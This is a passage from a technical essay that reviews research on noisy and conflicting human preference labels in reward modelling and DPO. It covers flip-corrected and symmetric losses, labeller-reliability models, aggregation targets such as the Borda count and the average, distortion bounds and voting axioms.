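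*Provably Robust DPO* (2024), by Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan, applies the corrected loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO). In two experiments, one with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected version did significantly better than plain DPO and better than label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as, say, 80% certain. Label smoothing can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't undo flips. It shrinks the gaps further, so an 88% majority that flips have cut to 73% becomes 64%.

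### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Another approach is to choose a loss that flips can't distort. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. With uniform flips, the expected loss is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\big(K-\ell(z)\big)=(1-2e)\,\ell(z)+eK$$

This is the clean loss, rescaled and shifted, so the same scores minimise both and there is no need to estimate $e$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+\exp(z))$, which is close to 0 when the model clearly agrees with the label and close to 1 when it clearly disagrees. The Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels on obvious pairs can change the scores a lot.

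The drawback of symmetric losses is that the learned reward gaps don't show how strongly labellers prefer one response to another. The loss is lowest when the gap is as wide as possible, whether labellers split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. The reward model can therefore rank responses correctly but not recover the preference probabilities. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any reward model with the correct ranking leads to a policy better than the starting one, even with a KL penalty. This doesn't guarantee the best policy, which depends on the sizes of the gaps.

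They state their ranking guarantee for all classification-calibrated losses. Minimising such a loss gives the majority's choice the higher score if the gap for each pair can be set freely. The Bradley–Terry loss is classification-calibrated, but a reward model's gaps all come from one set of scores, so they can't be set freely. The guarantee fails for this loss in Xing's example, which meets the stated assumptions but where the response that wins every contest still comes second. The guarantee holds for the sigmoid loss, at least in the limit of very wide gaps, because scores in the right order can then bring the loss on every pair close to its minimum at once. The same is true of the ramp loss, a similar loss made of straight lines. In the example with A, B, C and D, either loss would rank A above B as long as labellers compared the two at all. However, neither loss is convex, so training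 may not find the best scores.

To test these losses, the researchers had a network compare 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher true score.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (logistic) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

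The figures are accuracy at picking the larger digit in new pairs. With unlimited data, uniform label flips would probably not have changed the ranking learned with the logistic loss, so its accuracy collapsed mostly because the data was limited. The network trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times, enough to memorise many of the wrong labels.

The differences were smaller for language models. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, plain DPO's win rate against reference answers fell from 60.3% with no added flips to 55.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. With the sigmoid loss, it fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. More than half of the sigmoid loss's advantage at 40% flips was therefore already present without them. Either the original labels already contained mistakes or the sigmoid loss helps for some other reason.

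### Finding the wrong labels

When flips depend on the pair, it would help to know which labels are wrong. A single label says little about this. If A's true score is 1 point above B's, labellers who make no slips still choose B 27% of the time, so a vote for B is weak evidence of a flip. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out the limit. Suppose the true gap $d$ is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible test then misclassifies the label with probability

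$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where $e$ is again the base of natural logarithms. That is 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. To find every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons, the gaps must be at least about $\log n$, or roughly 10 for 20,000 comparisons. Real data contain many closer pairs, so no method can find all the flips from one label per pair.

Methods that try to correct individual labels therefore need an extra assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a pair's flip rate can be predicted from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the scores the model currently assigns. A logistic regression turns these features into a flip probability for each pair, and training alternates between fitting this regression and updating the policy. If the estimated probability exceeds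 one half, training pushes the policy towards the response the label rejected.

The method recovers the clean solution if the flip probabilities are right. Xu and colleagues also prove that training finds the right flip probabilities, but only if the preference model is already right, so each result depends on the other. If A wins 60% of its comparisons, the true rate could be 60% with no flips or 90% with 37.5% flips, and only the assumed form of the regression can distinguish the two. The features also don't include which response won, so they can describe pairs that confuse people but not a habit of choosing the longer answer.

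The researchers tested their method by flipping labels according to a rule based on such features. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO picked the better response 51.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for their method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 65.0% and 78.9%. The tests suited the method because the flips did follow a logistic rule. The researchers made the task harder by giving the method only the length features, but people's mistakes are probably less regular. The tests still show how harmful patterned flips can be. On another dataset, where the better and worse responses look very different, flipping just 10% of labels cut plain DPO's win rate against its starting model from 87% to 34%.

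Luo and colleagues assume instead that most labels are right and that an initial fit can show which ones look wrong. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A label with weight 1 is fully trusted, one with weight one half has no effect, and one with weight 0 is treated as reversed. Every comparison starts at 1 and stays there unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough. Training then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy.

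In simulations with linear scores and labels flipped only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and less than 1% of the correct ones. It did much worse when flips depended on a feature unrelated to true quality. Such flips shift the learned weights towards the wrong features. The angle between the learned and true weights was 0.59 for plain DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.15 for a model trained on clean labels. Correcting for the known flip rate didn't reduce the angle.

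They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates, as judged by another reward model, against a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
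| Flip-corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another recent method, uses the size of the model's gap between the two responses to estimate whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied. Both it and RW-DPO held up very well when labels were flipped, but apparently not because they identified the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, although flipped pairs received no more than a proportionate share of its corrections. Both methods also beat plain DPO on data with no added flips, so they may work mainly by keeping the policy from fitting any single label too closely.

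In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For each pair, they averaged the gap between the models' scores for the response labelled better and the one labelled worse. The average gap was negative, contradicting the label, on about 25% of the training pairs. In one of these, the labeller had apparently preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. When they sorted validation pairs by average gap, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 16% of the time in the group with the lowest gaps and 96% in the group with the highest. A model trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on new pairs, and reversing those labels improved it.

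*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which discards suspect labels instead of reversing them. It matches labelled examples with the model's predictions, favouring matches where the texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score. Ordinary optimal transport finds the best overall way to match all the data. SelectiveRM uses partial optimal transport, which matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data and leaves out the examples that fit worst. These tend to have labels that conflict with those on similar texts, and they have no influence on that training step. The best $\kappa$ is about one minus the noise rate, so the method still needs an estimate of that rate.

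After the researchers flipped some labels in three datasets, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A policy trained against the PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 0.745 on the HarmBench safety benchmark, compared with 0.727 after ordinary training. But the researchers trained these models on labels for single responses and didn't test the method on pairs.

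Pan and colleagues also ran a standard error-detection tool on the original datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, the dataset based on Reddit votes. Many of the flagged labels are probably not errors. A reward model trained on SHP did well in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, but SHP's labels would carry almost no information if 48% of them were random flips.

### Using the labellers' identities

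If the dataset records who gave each label, a model can estimate how reliable each person is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give labeller $s$ a reliability $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1 and assume

$$P(a\succ b\mid s)=\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_a-r_b)\big)$$

A labeller with $\beta_s=1$ follows the Bradley–Terry formula, one with $\beta_s=0$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta_s=-1$ tends to choose the worse response. An older model, Crowd-BT, gives each labeller a constant flip rate. On easy pairs, a careless labeller in Crowd-BT still makes mistakes at their usual flip rate, while a labeller with $\beta_s=0.5$ rarely does.

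Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so whether the ranking or its reverse is correct can't be determined from the labels alone. That requires an outside assumption, usually that people are right more often than wrong.

On ordinary data the gains were small. For 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, accuracy rose from 79.0% with plain Bradley–Terry to 79.2%. The people who collected that dataset had already removed labellers who failed obvious comparisons. For the reading difficulty of short passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better, at 70.0%. The advantage grew when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all labellers. Plain Bradley–Terry then did substantially worse, while the models with reliabilities declined much less.

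Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, and each labeller made about 61. In language-model data, a response usually appears only once. Shejole and colleagues leave it to future work to combine reliabilities with features of the responses.

### Does filtering remove minority taste?

All of these methods look for labels that don't fit, and those include a minority's honest choices. Suppose A gets 80% of the votes. Everyone may prefer A and 20% of the labels may be mistakes, or 20% of people may actually prefer B. With one anonymous label per pair, both cases produce the same data.

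The flip-corrected loss can't distinguish labelling mistakes from real disagreement. If 80% of labels favour A and $e$ is set to 20%, it treats every label for B as a mistake and widens the reward gap without limit. Plain Bradley–Terry training would set the gap at 1.39. If the starting policy produced A and B equally often and $\beta$ were 1, the plain model would lead to a policy that still produced B 20% of the time, while the corrected model would eliminate B. Symmetric losses have the same effect because minimising them widens the gap whatever the size of the majority.

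Xu and colleagues' method can separate mistakes from taste only if different features predict each. Length is the first feature listed for the method, and it was also the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study of why labellers differ. The method could therefore easily treat a preference for short answers as a tendency to flip labels. RW-DPO similarly treats a label as suspect when the model contradicts it, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues checked their suspect labels against GPT-4, but its judgments also reflect preferences, so its agreement that a label is wrong doesn't prove that the labeller made a mistake.

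SelectiveRM does better when a minority's preference depends on something in the prompt, such as a request for a religious answer. The minority's labels will then agree with those on similar prompts, and the method can keep them. If the preference depends on who is labelling, the minority's labels will conflict with those on similar prompts, and the method will tend to drop them. The paper's conference page, under the slightly different title *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*, lists disagreement between people alongside tiredness and mistakes as a reason why labels are unreliable.

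Reliability models use more information, including whether the same people keep disagreeing with the rest. They can therefore distinguish a minority from random clickers, whose reliability is close to zero. But someone who consistently wants the opposite of the majority gets a negative reliability, as a saboteur would. The model then counts each of that person's choices as evidence for the other response, which is worse than ignoring those choices. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that people may have different standards on subjective tasks, but their method infers one true label per pair and gives more weight to pairs on which labellers agree.

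Asking the same labellers again would distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. Suppose 100 labellers judge the same pair twice, without remembering their first answers, and 80% of the votes go to A each time. If everyone prefers A but each labeller independently has a 20% chance of choosing B by mistake, about 68 will give the same answer twice, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If 20 labellers really prefer B and no one makes a mistake, all 100 will. Few preference datasets include such repeats, and without them a developer who discards the votes for B can't know whether they were mistakes.

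## What is learned when labellers want different things?

If 20 labellers in 100 really want response B, correcting for mistakes will not remove the disagreement. The reward model has to combine these different wishes, which researchers call heterogeneous preferences, into one score. To judge how well it does this, we first have to define the right combination.

### Which target?

Suppose nine labellers in ten score response A at 0.5 and response B at 1. The tenth finds B offensive and scores it at −10, but also scores A at 0.5. The majority prefers B, but A has the higher average score, 0.5 against −0.1. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would also choose A. If each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, B wins 56% of the comparisons, so an ordinary reward model ranks B first.

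Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this example and argue that the average is the natural target. They reason that a person's choices determine their scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. Suppose Ann scores A at 0 and B at 3, while Ben scores A at 2 and B at 1. The average favours B, and so does a rule that protects the worst off, because the worst-off person gets 0 from A and 1 from B. If we add 5 to both of Ann's scores, the average still favours B, but the rule switches to A, because the worst-off person now gets 2 from A and 1 from B.

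They prove that if a rule combines people's scores for each response separately, and its ranking never depends on these constants, it must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. The proof assumes that scores can take any value in some range and that the rule is continuous or monotone. The result excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. It does not require equal weights, but Shirali and colleagues say that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

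The proof doesn't exclude the Borda count, because a response's Borda count also depends on its opponents' scores. It excludes the worst-off rule only because choices don't reveal any labeller's zero point. A developer might be able to establish one by also asking labellers whether each response is acceptable.

The more serious objection is that people's scales may not be comparable. Under Bradley–Terry, the size of a person's score gap measures only how consistently that person chooses, and labellers differ in this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the same labeller may also be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Suppose Ann prefers A to B by 1 unit, and Ben prefers B to A by 2 units. If Ann's consistency triples her fitted gap and Ben's leaves his unchanged, the fitted gaps are 3 for A and 2 for B. The average of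 the fitted gaps then favours A, although B is better on average. If we can't compare people's scales, the argument that rules out the worst-off rule also rules out the average, because multiplying one person's scores by ten could reverse the group's ranking.

I think the average is a reasonable default when labellers are about equally careful, but choosing it is a moral decision that no theorem settles. Shirali and colleagues likewise call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

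### Why anonymous choices cannot reveal the average

Even if everyone agrees that the average is the target, the usual data don't determine it. Here are two populations choosing between A and B.

| Population | Share of people | How often they choose A | Score gap, A minus B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 100% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Split | 80% | 68.5% | +0.78 | −0.30 |
| | 20% | 1% | −4.60 | |

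In the split population A also wins 55% of the time, since $0.8\times0.685+0.2\times0.01=0.55$. If each anonymous person gives only one label, the labels from the two populations have the same distribution, even though A is better on average in the first population and B is better on average in the second.

This happens because the logistic function is curved. A person whose gap is −4.60 already chooses B 99% of the time, so doubling the strength of their preference would hardly change the data but would change the average gap a lot. If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the gap, we could calculate the average gap exactly from the win rate.

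Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for two or more responses, two or more types of person, and any choice rule whose probabilities change continuously with the score gap. If it is unknown who gave each label, and the number of labels depends only on the average scores, no method can rank responses by average score better than chance by a fixed margin in every population. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's scores by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average scores stay the same, but each response wins between 49.5% and 50.5% of its comparisons. With larger multiples, the data approach coin tosses, whatever the true ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large even with two people and two responses.

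These results depend on some people having very strong preferences. If nobody's gap could exceed 1 in either direction, a 55% win rate would put the average gap between 0.19 and 0.23, a range narrow enough for most purposes. So the average is hardest to recover on questions where a minority cares intensely, and knowing the average often matters most on those questions.

### When the middle option wins

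Ordinary training ranks responses by Borda count, which can favour an option that few people strongly want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size score summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, and only group 3 likes it best, by one point. But it beats the short summary 73% of the time with groups 1 and 3 and 5% of the time with group 2, or 50.3% of the time overall. It also beats the long summary 50.3% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first if all pairs are equally common.

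The medium summary leads by only about 0.013 points. With best-of-N sampling, that is enough for it to be chosen whenever the sample contains one. With a KL penalty, the main harm is that the reward model scores the three lengths almost equally. If the starting policy produces them equally often and $\beta=1$, the policy trained on the learned scores writes a medium summary 34% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy that is best on average.

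Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see whether real opinions produce such conflicts. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and inferred each group's scores from how often it chose each answer. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average score was highest for the fourth answer, "not at all likely".

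They then varied how often each answer served as an opponent, without dropping any answer. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, this could change the Borda ranking in 306 and the top answer in 136. In about half of the affected questions, moving 23% of the opponents from some answers to others was enough. The average ranking never changes in this test, because it doesn't depend on opponents. The counts include every question for which some reweighting changes the order, so they don't show how often an ordinary dataset would produce the wrong ranking. Survey answers also describe the respondents and aren't competing responses to a prompt. Still, 80% of the rankings stayed the same under every reweighting, which suggests that the problem is real but far from universal.

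### How much can this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the worst case. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_a-u_b))$, where $u$ is the person's value and $\eta$ is how sharply people choose. At $\eta=5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, given unlimited data and the worst possible population, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

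If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. This is about 2.5 at $\eta=5$ and 5 at $\eta=10$. Their proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. At $\eta=5$, suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Nearly all of the first group choose A, and 38% of the second group do, so A wins half its comparisons. Its average value is 0.20, against 0.08 for any other response, but the data contain nothing that would single it out.

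The bounds for particular methods are as follows, for large $\eta$.

| Method | Policy free to choose any response | Policy under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\eta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |

Nash learning, which trains a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against any other policy's, has the best possible guarantee. If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of the reward model under a KL budget has no upper limit.

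The example behind the exponential bound is extreme. Suppose that $\eta=10$ and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value only B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but the minority makes B lose slightly less often than A. If C is more than about 21,000 times as common as A or B in the comparisons, the reward model scores B above A. Suppose also that the starting policy almost never produces C and produces A and B equally often. A modest KL budget can't make C common, but it lets the policy move almost entirely to B, whose average value is 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for A.

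The harm therefore requires comparisons very different from what the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. One of them, Nika Haghtalab, revisits the question with Kazusato Oko and others in a 2026 paper subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

### Unanimity, majorities and near-copies

One can also check whether a method satisfies basic principles of fair voting, instead of measuring the loss. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests two such principles. Pareto optimality requires the ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can produce one.

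Bradley–Terry training satisfies the first principle but not the second when each response has its own score and all pairs are equally common. Ge and colleagues prove that it can violate both when scores are linear in fixed features. The same is true of every convex loss that never decreases as the model's disagreement with a label grows, provided the loss can be lower than it is when the two responses have equal scores.

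A version of their construction shows how a model can give no weight to a quality that every labeller values. Suppose response A has length 2 and accuracy 1, B has length 1 and accuracy 1, and C has 0 for both. Everyone values accuracy, but 60% of people like length and rank the responses A, B, C, while 40% dislike it enough to rank them C, B, A. People therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly, at 0.54 for A, 0.27 for B and 0 for C. A is one unit longer than B and scores 0.27 more. B is one unit longer than C and one unit more accurate, yet it also scores 0.27 more, so the fitted weight on accuracy is zero.

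Suppose there are two more responses, D and E, where D is 0.1 more accurate and E is 0.05 longer. If every labeller values a unit of accuracy 0.8 times as much as the 60% value a unit of length, they all prefer D, but the model scores E higher. Training on unanimous votes for D doesn't change this if that pair is a tenth as common as each of the others.

Replacing each split vote with its majority isn't enough either. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They construct a rule that satisfies both principles, based on how many majority contests each response wins and subject to any unanimous preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure of unanimity beyond linear scores. *Axiom Satisfiability of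 Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a practical algorithm that still violates the two principles, but less often than linear Bradley–Terry training does.

A third principle is that adding near-copies of a response shouldn't change the scores much. Procaccia and colleagues prove that ordinary training violates this principle, and they tested this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, after which descriptions about art did. Their weighted loss, which gives a response less weight when others resemble it, produced nearly the same scores on both datasets. The researchers don't claim that responses often cluster this clearly in practice.

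### Is a compromise what a shared system should give?

One argument for ordinary training is that a shared system ought to compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour a response that no group strongly opposes over one with fewer but more enthusiastic supporters. If everyone has to receive the same summary, a medium one spares groups 1 and 2 from getting the length they like least. The survey also gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first response as fairer.

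This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the average as a failure. But the Borda count is an unreliable way to find compromises, because it measures how often a response wins and not how strongly other people object to it. In the example with the offensive response, it picks the response that a tenth of people find intolerable. Its choice can also change depending on which other responses a developer happens to sample for comparison. Critics of the Borda count also say that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. A chatbot doesn't always need to compromise, since it can ask a user how long the summary should be.

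Finding a fair compromise also requires richer data than one comparison per person, because indifferent labellers and two equal, opposed camps both produce evenly split labels.

### What more information from labellers buys

Two labels from the same person help a great deal in telling apart the two populations from the earlier table. Suppose everyone judges A against B twice, and the two choices are independent given that person's scores. Then 50.5% of people give the same answer both times in the population where people are alike, compared with 65% in the split population.

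Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. If the average gap is $\bar\Delta$ and the gaps vary between people with variance $V$, then A's win rate is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Plain DPO in effect uses only the first term. They prove that the standard kind of estimator, which minimises a sum of losses over labels, can't recover $V$ from anonymous data. With pairs of labels from the same person, a second model can learn how often two choices occur together, and $V$ can be approximated from that. The two labels don't have to compare the same pair of responses, as long as the second model can generalise.

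In the split population, the true win rate is 55%. The first term alone gives 43%, and the correction raises this to 51%, which removes about two-thirds of the error. In a simulation with three types of people, plain DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the same responses as the policy that is best on average. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports stronger results for linear scores. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, and a developer can then optimise any target they choose.

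If developers know who gave each label, they can also change how much each label counts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary training can then reach any weighted average of people's preferences, while training on anonymous labels can reach at most one outcome, whichever comparisons the developer collects. In the split population, the minority's labels would have to make up 38% of the total instead of 20%, but calculating that share requires the developer to already know how strongly each group feels.

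With a label from every group on every pair, there is an exact method that doesn't require this knowledge. It uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose the gaps are $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$ for $k$ groups of equal size. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the odds that a unanimous vote goes to A are

$$\frac{\prod_i\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\prod_i\sigma(-\Delta_i)}=e^{\Delta_1+\cdots+\Delta_k}$$

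The log-odds among unanimous votes therefore equal $k$ times the average gap. If one group prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 2, they agree about 32% of the time. Their unanimous votes favour B with log-odds of 1, twice the average gap of 0.5.

Methods such as DPO train the policy directly on the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss for such a method that finds the best policy for the average must ignore all pairs on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the policy's probabilities. The share of pairs ignored can grow quickly with the number of groups. When ten groups are each undecided between two responses, they all agree in only about one vote in 500.

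The researchers tested the method by relabelling Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with three artificial groups, which preferred long, short and medium texts respectively. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the groups' average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get unanimous votes, the researchers resampled each pair's labels until all three groups agreed, which would take many more labels with real people. A developer who can train a separate reward model for each group can avoid this extra labelling by averaging the models' scores and relabelling the data with the result, though the groups' scales must still be comparable.

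The time people take to decide also provides information about their preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a noisy running total that drifts towards one response or the other at a speed equal to the difference in value. The person chooses when the total reaches a boundary. The choices alone, without their timing, follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strong preference produces a fast decision, so in the split population the 20% who strongly prefer B would take, on average, less than half as long as the others.

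The researchers derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the true mean preference. This works even when each anonymous person makes only one choice, and with unlimited data it reduces the distortion to 1. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimated preferences pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for plain Bradley–Terry. Both estimates were good, so the practical gain was small.

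To compare strength of preference between people, the method assumes that all labellers have the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. If they aren't, an impulsive labeller will look like one who cares intensely. Labellers also have to read the AI responses, which may take much longer than choosing between them. The researchers discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

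### Keeping more than one score

A reward model can also represent disagreement instead of averaging over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who connected reward models with the Borda count, proposed a model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. A developer can treat a wide spread as a sign that people may disagree about a response, and a cautious policy could avoid responses with a substantial chance of a very low score. But a spread learned from anonymous labels depends partly on the assumed shape of the score distribution. The two populations in the table produce identical labels for A and B, so the model would have to predict the same spread for both populations.

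*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. For the three people whose combined colour preferences form a cycle, three equally weighted models, each with one person's ranking, would reproduce all the two-to-one majorities, which no single score can do.

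Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. A number of models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the average squared error in the vote shares down to $\varepsilon$. The researchers also prove that removing models that represent extreme views worsens calibration by only a limited amount, though the guarantee is loose. In their experiments, the ensembles matched vote shares better than the best possible single ranking did. This is a weak comparison, because a single ranking predicts a share of 0% or 100% for every pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts shares in between.

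The ensemble's members may not correspond to real groups, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares. Averaging their scores therefore doesn't recover the average of people's true scores. The ensemble is more useful for producing varied responses. Developers can train one policy for each reward model, and the system can then show the user several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random using the ensemble's weights. If 60% of people want a secular reply to a message about grief and 40% want a religious one, picking at random preserves those proportions across many conversations. But if the random choice doesn't depend on who is asking, only 52% of users get the kind of reply they want, compared with 60% if everyone gets the secular one.

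## What if labellers share a bias or cannot see what matters?

An ensemble of scores helps when labellers want different things, but not when most of them make the same mistake, because shared mistakes don't tend to cancel out as independent slips do. Suppose the longer of two answers to a medical question contains a serious error, and each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing it because it looks more thorough. A majority of nine labellers picks the worse answer 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time.

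A shared bias can also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, but A is the shortest and C the longest. If labellers' preference for length adds nothing to A, 1.5 to B and 3 to C, they choose as if the scores were 2, 2.5 and 3, so C beats A 73% of the time. These votes pass the cycle test because the log-odds of C beating B and B beating A sum to the log-odds of C beating A. With unlimited data, the reward model predicts every vote share exactly but ranks the three responses in reverse. More generally, Xing proves that if labellers give every pair equal attention and each response carries a fixed bonus, the learned score is a multiple of the true score plus the bonus.

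### Attention and default tendencies

Xing's model of a labeller with limited attention is

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=b+\alpha\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between A and B, meaning the score gap a labeller would report after weighing everything relevant by the standard the developer intended. The attention $\alpha \ge 0$ measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default tendency $b$ is the labeller's lean towards A for other reasons, such as A's position on the screen, format or length. With $b=0$ and $\alpha=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

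The formula comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort. If effort is proportional to the information a choice uses, the log-odds of choosing the first option in a particular case equal the person's overall tendency to choose it plus the difference in value divided by the effort per unit of information. Halving the effort per unit therefore doubles the attention. Xing uses this result to motivate the formula, but then assumes that the formula holds.

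An older perception experiment gives some idea of how much attention can vary. Its 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Xing found that the same difference in angle shifted the log-odds of choosing a bar six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Each extra second spent looking at a bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference between the bars (1.14). This doesn't prove that looking influences the choice, because people may also look longer at a bar they have already begun to choose. The differences between participants could reflect eyesight as much as effort.

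### Close pairs and hidden differences

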